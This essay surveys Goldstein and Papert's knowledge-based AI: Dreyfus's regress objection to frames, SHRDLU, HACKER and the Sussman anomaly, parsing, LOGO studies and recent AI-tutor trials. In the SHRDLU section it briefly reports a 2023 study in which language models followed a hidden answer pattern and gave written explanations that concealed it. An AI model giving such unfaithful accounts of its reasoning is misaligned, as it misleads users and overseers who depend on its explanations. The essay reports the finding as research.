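Dreyfus's argument about the birthday story (in his version, Janet buys a kite) starts from the rule that a person who has one of something does not want another just like it. The rule fails for dollar bills, cookies and marbles. Goldstein and Papert had replied in advance that a story must mention any exception to a default. Dreyfus answered that no author would bother to explain that a child can enjoy a second cookie. The programmer must therefore store the exceptions, he argued, but these have exceptions too, since one cookie is plenty if it is three feet across and nobody needs a thousand marbles, though a marble fanatic might want them. Dreyfus concluded that any rule about what is normal needs further knowledge of when to apply it, and that nobody can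 write all of this down.

Choosing the right frame is a separate problem. Well-dressed babies and new toys might suggest a birthday party or a beauty contest. To recognise the situation, a program has to pick out the features that matter, but which features matter depends on the situation. Dreyfus raised this objection to KRL, a language that Winograd and Daniel Bobrow were developing for frame-like descriptions. If the program uses the wider context to identify its situation, it must first identify that context, and Dreyfus asked, "where would such a regress stop?"

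Dreyfus's best-known wording came much later, in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), where he wrote that any program using frames would face a "regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". Physics World's *why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* credits these words to his 1972 book, which came out two years before Minsky's paper on frames.

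Philosophers often call this difficulty "the frame problem", a name that does not come from Minsky's frames. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defined it as the difficulty of explaining how a system with no magical powers can respond to what is relevant in its context.

Minsky and his colleagues replied that a program does not need the right frame at the start. In Minsky's scheme, the program tries a frame on partial evidence, tests whether it fits, and uses any mismatch to choose a replacement. If no stored frame fits well enough and the matter is important, the program adapts the best one and remembers the result. Goldstein and Papert went further, writing that without a theory of debugging their account of understanding "would have a fatal flaw".

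Dreyfus found it implausible that people use such trial and error. When a character in a story enters a restaurant to get change for a parking meter, we don't assume he wants a meal and then correct ourselves when no waitress brings a menu.

The regress argument is convincing against any attempt to list every exception. But people misread situations too, and a program could stop checking once its interpretation was good enough for the purpose. A harder problem is that a program can repair a frame only if it can tell which mismatches matter. A birthday party with no cake is still a birthday party, but one with no birthday is probably something else. Adapting frames therefore reduces how much knowledge a program needs in advance, but the program must still judge what is relevant, and Goldstein and Papert did not explain how it would do so.

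### Are frames only logic?

Some researchers who had no objection to formal methods also doubted the value of frames. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a champion of logic, thought it unlikely that a small number of known patterns would cover almost all the situations people face, as Dreyfus noted. Patrick Hayes, who also favoured logic, concluded in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) that most of the idea was a new notation for parts of first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties and their relations.

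The tickling example shows what he meant. One can replace the frame with a statement that every act of tickling has an agent, a patient and an instrument, and treat each slot as a relation between the act and whatever fills it. Until then, researchers had explained a frame's meaning mainly by what a program did with it. According to *Frame-Based Systems*, an account of the later research, people who cared about formal meaning found this unsatisfying.

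Defaults are harder to translate into logic. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. But if we assume that Jack doesn't want a second top and then learn that he collects them, we drop the assumption. Logicians responded with systems that allow a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. In the standard example, we assume a bird flies unless we have reason to think otherwise. These systems made defaults precise, but somebody still has to supply those reasons, so they don't resolve the problem Dreyfus raised with his examples of cookies and marbles.

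Hayes's criticism weakens the claim that frames replaced logic more than the claim that they are useful. Goldstein and Papert could accept that the birthday frame and the rules about returned goods support the same conclusion. They objected that a program would struggle to find the rules in time, and translating frames into logic does not help with that. Frames did prove a useful way to organise information, and object-oriented programming languages, now very common, adopted the same principles.

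### What Goldstein and Papert left unsolved

Goldstein and Papert asked how a system acquires its knowledge and how it handles a situation for which it has none. They also raised questions about demons. Two demons might interpret the same sentence differently. The program has to decide when to deactivate a demon, since a story that begins with Jack's birthday may move on to a day at school, where a remark about taking something back may have nothing to do with presents. If the story returns to the party, the program has to revive the old expectations. Goldstein and Papert did not know whether frames for words, contexts and themes should work in layers, each using the results of the one below, or whether all should examine the sentence directly. These engineering questions overlap with Dreyfus's, because deciding which demons should be active means deciding what is relevant now.

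Schank hoped that a program would eventually learn as a child does, without people having to supply its knowledge. Dreyfus called this an evasion. He argued that children learn particular facts against a background of bodily skills and shared practices, which they pick up without being told, and that a computer would lack this background.

### Pronouns after language models

Puzzles like Charniak's later became a standard test for AI. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gets one of the two wrong. The best programs in a 2016 contest did only a little better than guessing.

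Language models changed this quickly. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems, and filtered out many that a model could solve from simple word associations. The best model they tested got about 79% right, against 94% for people. After training on these problems, a model got about 90% on Levesque's original set, and later models have narrowed the gap on WinoGrande too. These models learned from text, without anyone writing a birthday frame or a rule about suitcases for them. Goldstein and Papert did not consider this way of acquiring knowledge.

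Some of this success may be recall, and Charniak's story is very likely in the training text, so a test should alter the story in a way that changes the answer. If Janet buys a bag of marbles and Penny mentions that Jack already has some, a model with knowledge of how children play should not predict that he will return the new ones. Dreyfus thought a programmer could never finish listing unstated exceptions of this kind.

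The success of these models is consistent with part of Dreyfus's argument. He objected to the attempt to write common sense down as explicit facts and rules, and in his 1992 preface he welcomed neural networks because they learn from examples instead. But he also held that recognising what is relevant depends on moods, concerns and bodily skills, and this part has held up less well. In 1979 he wrote that a program had not understood a restaurant story until it could answer simple questions, such as whether the waitress wore clothes and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Current language models answer such questions easily, though they have no bodies. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned from text written by people who do. That may well explain where the knowledge came from, but a defender who says this accepts that a system can acquire much of it by reading.

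## Programs that examine their own procedures, and what schools could learn from them

Adapting a stored frame to an unfamiliar case is a kind of debugging, and a program can't debug its own procedures without a record of what it did and why. Goldstein and Papert called this self-knowledge. At the simplest level, a program observes its own behaviour well enough to answer questions about it. A more skilful program uses those observations to decide what to do next. The most sophisticated programs learn from them by repairing their procedures, generalising them, or tailoring them to a particular problem.

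### SHRDLU's reasons

SHRDLU recorded each event, the reason for it, and what it accomplished. In Winograd's published dialogue, the user asks when the program picked up a green pyramid, and it answers that it did so while stacking a red cube and two large blocks. As the user keeps asking why, the program explains that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, got rid of it to clear the red cube, cleared the cube to put it on a large green one, and put it there to build the stack, which it did "because you asked me to."

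Each answer comes from one step higher in the program's record of goals and subgoals, and the answers stop at the user's request because the record has nothing above it. The answers can be trusted in one narrow way, because the goals they give are the ones that controlled the arm. Language models' explanations come with no such guarantee. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often wrongly chose A on new questions, and their written explanations did not mention the pattern.

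SHRDLU also used its records while parsing. When it reached "and", a special routine noted the last phrase SHRDLU had completed and looked for a similar one after the conjunction. In "Pick up the red block and put it in the box", the last phrase before "and" is "the red block", but no noun phrase follows, so the routine looked further back, to the whole command "Pick up the red block", and matched it with the second command, "put it in the box".

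A record of goals doesn't show that a program understands what its words mean. In the same dialogue, the user tells SHRDLU that he owns the blue pyramid and the blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. When he asks whether he owns the box, the program correctly answers no. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, Simon (1977) objected that SHRDLU only checks whether an object has the label "owned". He wanted a program that could recall how it had acquired a box or check for a receipt, and that treated requests to move its own box differently from requests to move someone else's.

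Dreyfus quoted this objection with approval but thought even these abilities would not be enough. The program would also have to understand that it could not own anything, because it did not belong to a community in which owning makes sense. This seems a weaker point than Simon's. A monk who has renounced property still understands what property is, and a program could represent its own lack of legal rights as easily as a monk's. Simon's tests are more useful because they describe what SHRDLU lacked in terms a programmer could act on.

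### HACKER builds a tower

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's procedures for moving blocks, but Sussman's HACKER, described in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), wrote and repaired its own. It first tried a library of procedures indexed by the problems they solve, and wrote a new procedure if none applied.

Sussman explained in *Progress Report* (1973) that the simplest repairs began with an error message. If HACKER tried to put A on B while C was sitting on A, the action failed. HACKER traced the failure to a comment listing what the action required, found that A needed a clear top, and wrote code to clear it. The new code also worked for taller piles. HACKER marked each completed subgoal as protected so that it could detect any later step that would undo that subgoal.

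In a harder example from Goldstein and Papert, blocks A, B and C are on the table, and HACKER has to put A on B and B on C.

1. HACKER assumes that it can achieve the two goals separately, in the order given, and puts A on B.
2. It now needs to lift B. Its hand can lift only one block at a time, so it takes A off again.
3. It puts B on C. The second goal is complete, but A is back on the table and the first goal is undone.
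4. HACKER classifies the failure as "prerequisite clobbers brother goal": preparing for one goal has destroyed another goal in the same plan.
5. It applies the standard repair for this type, which is to do first the goal whose preparation caused the damage. Putting B on C and then A on B works.
6. It edits its tower-building procedure and adds a comment that towers of any height should be built from the bottom up.

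An older program might have returned to the start and tried the other order without learning anything. HACKER learned a rule about towers by applying a more general idea, which also covers the mistake of painting a ladder and then needing it to paint the ceiling.

That generality is impressive, but it fits awkwardly with the essay's main argument. Sussman kept HACKER's knowledge of blocks separate from its knowledge of programming, and hoped that perhaps 50 coding tricks would cover almost all of the programming knowledge. A small set of methods that works in any subject is close to what supporters of the power strategy were looking for. Goldstein and Papert could call these methods knowledge about debugging, but only by using "knowledge" in their broadest sense.

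### The Sussman anomaly

The repair fails after a small change to the starting position. Suppose C begins on top of A, with B beside them on the table, and the goals stay the same. AI researchers now call this problem the Sussman anomaly.

| Order of goals | Achieving the first goal | Achieving the second goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on B, then B on C | Move C to the table; put A on B | Take A off B; put B on C | A is no longer on B |
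| B on C, then A on B | Put B on C, which is still on A | Move B and then C to the table; put A on B | B is no longer on C |

The best solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and put A on B. The first and last moves serve the goal of getting A onto B, while the middle one serves the other goal, getting B onto C. No program that finishes one goal before starting the other can find this plan.

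Tate (1974) noted that HACKER and an earlier planner, STRIPS, could sometimes recover by repeating a goal that had been undone. This works here, but the first order then takes five moves and the second takes seven, when three are enough. According to Nau (1993), the problem attracted so much interest mainly because of the quality of the best plan that existing methods could produce.

Tate (1975) traced the trouble to solving goals in sequence, because each goal must then stay true while the program works on the next. A planner that instead considered every way of interleaving the steps would need the kind of search that knowledge was meant to replace, since two five-step plans can be interleaved in 252 ways and two ten-step plans in 184,756. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve the other as well.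 The plan for getting A onto B is to move C to the table and then move A. Inserting "put B on C" between those moves solves the problem.

Knowledge of towers would also have solved the problem. The goals do not specify where C should go, but anyone who has built a tower knows that its bottom block must rest on something firm. If HACKER had added "C on the table" as a goal, its own rule about building from the bottom up would have produced the three-move plan. This supports Goldstein and Papert's preference for particular knowledge, although knowledge of towers helps only with towers, while Waldinger's method also applies to problems that don't involve blocks.

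### Parsing without backup

HACKER had trouble with control, which means selecting the piece of knowledge to use next. Parsers have the same problem at almost every word. Woods's augmented transition networks ranked the possible next steps and attached tests that could rule some out. The parser could also store what it had found and consult it later. If it still took a wrong path, it backed up and tried another.

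Goldstein and Papert expected that "in the next few years" people would build language systems that generally did not back up. They made an exception for sentences that also mislead people, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which "raced" means "that someone raced". They expected that the systems would not follow several analyses in parallel either, which they considered equivalent to backing up. They based this forecast on their view that backup compensates for missing knowledge, which researchers were steadily supplying.

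Their best evidence was a parser that Mitchell Marcus was building at MIT. "Have the students take the exam" is a command and "Have the students taken the exam?" is a question, but both begin with the same three words. A parser that commits to one reading at "have" will sometimes need to back up. Marcus's parser held "have" and "the students" in a buffer that normally had room for three words or phrases, and chose a reading only after it reached the next item.

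Marcus finished the parser, called PARSIFAL, and published a book about it in 1980. At least one such system therefore arrived within a few years, but the field as a whole did not adopt the approach. Kenneth Church and Ramesh Patil showed in 1982 how quickly ambiguity grows. "Put the block in the box on the table" has two analyses, and adding "in the kitchen" gives five. Adding three more such phrases, one at a time, gives 14, 42 and 132. Many parsers in the following decades kept several analyses at once and chose among them later, often using statistics.

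Parsers that never backed up became common in the 2000s, when Joakim Nivre and others used large collections of sentences that people had already analysed to train programs to choose each step. Marcus had led the work on the best-known collection, the Penn Treebank. In 2014 Danqi Chen and Christopher Manning described a parser of this type that handled over 1,000 sentences a second and linked about 92% of words to the right governing word.

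Goldstein and Papert were therefore right that enough knowledge could make backup unnecessary for most sentences, but wrong about the timing. They also expected researchers to formalise the knowledge, but in the successful parsers most of it came from training on examples. Language models usually work without an explicit parse. They don't back up as they process a sentence, but a network can represent several readings of it at once, so it is unclear whether Goldstein and Papert would have counted this as success.

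### The linguists' objection

Dresher and Hornstein (1976) argued in *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence to the scientific study* that a scientific theory of language must identify the principles that organise human languages and explain how children acquire them. A parser can work without doing either. They thought the features that made Winograd's system good at limited tasks also made it unsuitable as a theory. They criticised Minsky's frames more harshly. Because Minsky had not said which frames were possible or which parts of a frame could change, they thought he had "no theory of anything at all".

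The complaint about frames is fair, because if a frame can contain anything, no fact about language could show that people don't use frames. Winograd replied in the same journal in 1977 that his critics had mistaken the assumptions of one school, Chomsky's generative linguistics, for the requirements of science. He thought that the processes by which people produce and understand language were also a proper subject of study. That is a good defence of studying those processes, but it doesn't make SHRDLU a theory of how people carry them out.

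Chomsky and Piaget also disagreed about how children acquire language, a dispute Goldstein and Papert left open in their epilogue. Papert argued the point more fully at a 1975 meeting between Chomsky and Piaget. In the published version, *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, Papert (1980) argued that Chomsky considered certain rules of syntax unlearnable only because his idea of learning was too simple. Chomsky seemed to recognise only teaching, correction and passive observation, whereas in Piaget's account children experiment. Papert also doubted that a newborn could have an adult grammatical notion, and wanted researchers to look for the simpler structures from which it grows.

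His main illustration was a perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify pictures. Each of its detectors sees only a tiny region. The network adds up their yes-or-no answers, giving each a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. It seems impossible for such a machine to learn to tell how many separate blobs a picture contains, but a theorem of Euler's shows that it can. For black squares on a grid, forming blobs without holes,

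number of blobs = black squares − pairs of squares that share a side + complete 2 × 2 blocks.

Two adjoining squares give 2 − 1 = 1, and a 2 × 2 block gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Every term is something a local detector can register. An investigator who didn't know the theorem would find nothing like counting in the machine's wiring and might conclude that something was missing from the diagram. Papert thought that even someone who knew both the wiring and the mathematics could not say whether the ability was innate until the question was clearer.

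This is a good argument against inferring that something is innate because nobody can see how it could be learned. Papert claimed only that a stronger theory of learning makes it more plausible that children learn syntax, and he said that the argument doesn't show they do.

Language models have since strengthened Papert's case, because they learn grammar from text with no built-in rules of syntax. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi points out that they also do things formal linguistic theories have not attempted, such as keeping a whole discourse coherent. But they learn from far more language than any child hears. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) still hold that children have a universal grammar that limits the options, and that they quickly settle on the options their own language uses after hearing certain revealing sentences. In *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative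 Linguistics* (2024), Portelance and Jasbi argue that the two fields need not be rivals, since researchers can use such models to investigate what a learner must start with. A model that learned as well as a child from the amount of language a child hears would be much stronger evidence for Papert.

### Black boxes and glass boxes

Goldstein and Papert saw two uses for this research in schools. The obvious one was to build better computer tutors. Most teaching programs of the time contained so little knowledge of their subjects that they marked an answer wrong if it differed slightly from the expected one. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's program SOPHIE, which taught people to find faults in electronic circuits, could simulate the circuit. If a student asked for a measurement whose result already followed from earlier ones, SOPHIE pointed this out and discussed what the student had overlooked.

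Even a clever tutor of this kind is a black box to the pupil, who sees the questions and answers but not how the program produces them. Goldstein and Papert preferred what they called a glass box, a program whose workings pupils can study. They imagined a language laboratory in which pupils would write and test their own programs for understanding sentences. If a pupil's program interpreted the funny nose as a tickling instrument, the pupil would have to work out what people know about noses.

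Today's language models would make poor glass boxes, or programs whose workings a pupil can inspect, because their knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that even their developers can only partly interpret. A pupil could learn more about how language works from a small parser that fails than from one of these models.

### A bug in a sum

Goldstein and Papert had seen a child at a blackboard add 35 and 35 and get 610. The teacher could say little except that the answer was wrong, but they thought a teacher who knew about bugs could say much more.

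The child could add single digits, and treated 35 + 35 as two separate sums. Five and five make 10, three and three make 6, and writing the 6 in front of the 10 gives 610. This procedure is sensible and gives the right answer whenever no column adds up to more than nine, as in 34 + 25 = 59, so the child may well have used it successfully many times. The bug is treating the columns as independent, much as HACKER treated its two goals. To fix it, the child works from right to left, writes the 0 of the 10, and carries the 1 into the next column, which gives 70.

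A diagnosis like this can be tested. If the child uses this procedure, they should get 312 for 27 + 15. Brown and Burton developed the idea in 1978 by cataloguing the bugs in children's subtraction, and found that many wrong answers followed consistent faulty procedures. Later work by Kurt VanLehn showed that many pupils switched from one bug to another between tests or even within one, so a teacher can't always assume there is a stable procedure to repair.

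### Does programming teach planning?

Goldstein and Papert wanted pupils to learn about plans, procedures and bugs early, and offered LOGO as a start. Children who program a turtle to draw a house can see at once when the roof is in the wrong place, and they have a reason to find out why. Goldstein and Papert hoped the children would then use the same terms to talk about their reasoning in other subjects.

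Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested part of this hope at Bank Street College in New York in the early 1980s. Children aged 8 to 9 and 11 to 12 spent about 30 hours programming in LOGO over a school year. The researchers asked these children and classmates of the same ages who had not programmed to plan an efficient route for doing a set of classroom chores. The programmers planned no better than their classmates and revised their plans no more effectively.

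A smaller experiment was more encouraging. In 1984 Douglas Clements and Dominic Gullo randomly assigned 18 six-year-olds to use LOGO or ordinary teaching software for 12 weeks, in two 40-minute sessions a week. Afterwards, the LOGO group did better at noticing when instructions were incomplete and at giving directions, but not on tests of general cognitive development. With only nine children in each group, the evidence is suggestive at best.

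Papert objected in 1987 that studies like Pea and Kurland's tested LOGO like a drug, measuring its effect while everything else in the classroom stayed the same. Thirty hours of programming is far from the redesigned curriculum that he and Goldstein had proposed, but schools were being offered only LOGO, so the result still mattered to them. David Klahr and Sharon Carver found in 1988 that children who had explicit lessons in debugging also became better at correcting faulty written directions. This suggests that teachers need to teach debugging directly rather than expect children to learn it from programming alone.

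The evidence has since become more favourable. In 2019 Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros combined 105 studies of learning to program. The average benefit was 0.75 standard deviations for programming and 0.47 for other skills, including 0.57 for mathematics, 0.44 for awareness and control of one's own thinking, and about zero for reading and writing. Apart from literacy, these effects are substantial, but some of the studies compared programmers with pupils who had no special lessons, so part of the benefit may come from extra attention or novelty. That literacy showed little or no benefit counts against the hope that a vocabulary of plans and bugs would unite mathematics with language.

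### Smarter machines and smarter children

The organisers of a conference on the future of computers in education asked, "If the machines get smarter, will the children get smarter?" Goldstein and Papert answered "certainly not automatically", and a large trial published in 2025 supports their answer.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practising mathematics. One group had their usual books and notes, a second could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version designed as a tutor. For each problem, teachers had given the tutor the solution, common mistakes and suitable hints, and it was told not to reveal the answer. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the book group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. The pupils then took an exam without help. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower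 than the book group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the book group.

Many pupils had simply asked the chatbot for answers. The special tutor used knowledge about each problem and its likely bugs, as Goldstein and Papert would have recommended. This prevented most of the harm but did not raise exam scores.

Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, also in 2025, reported better results from an AI tutor in a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, and the researchers varied which topic went with which method. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class. These were able undergraduates studying only two topics, and the tests came soon after the lessons and covered the same physics. The trial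 is good evidence that a carefully designed tutor can speed up learning, but it did not measure whether students became better at solving problems in other subjects.
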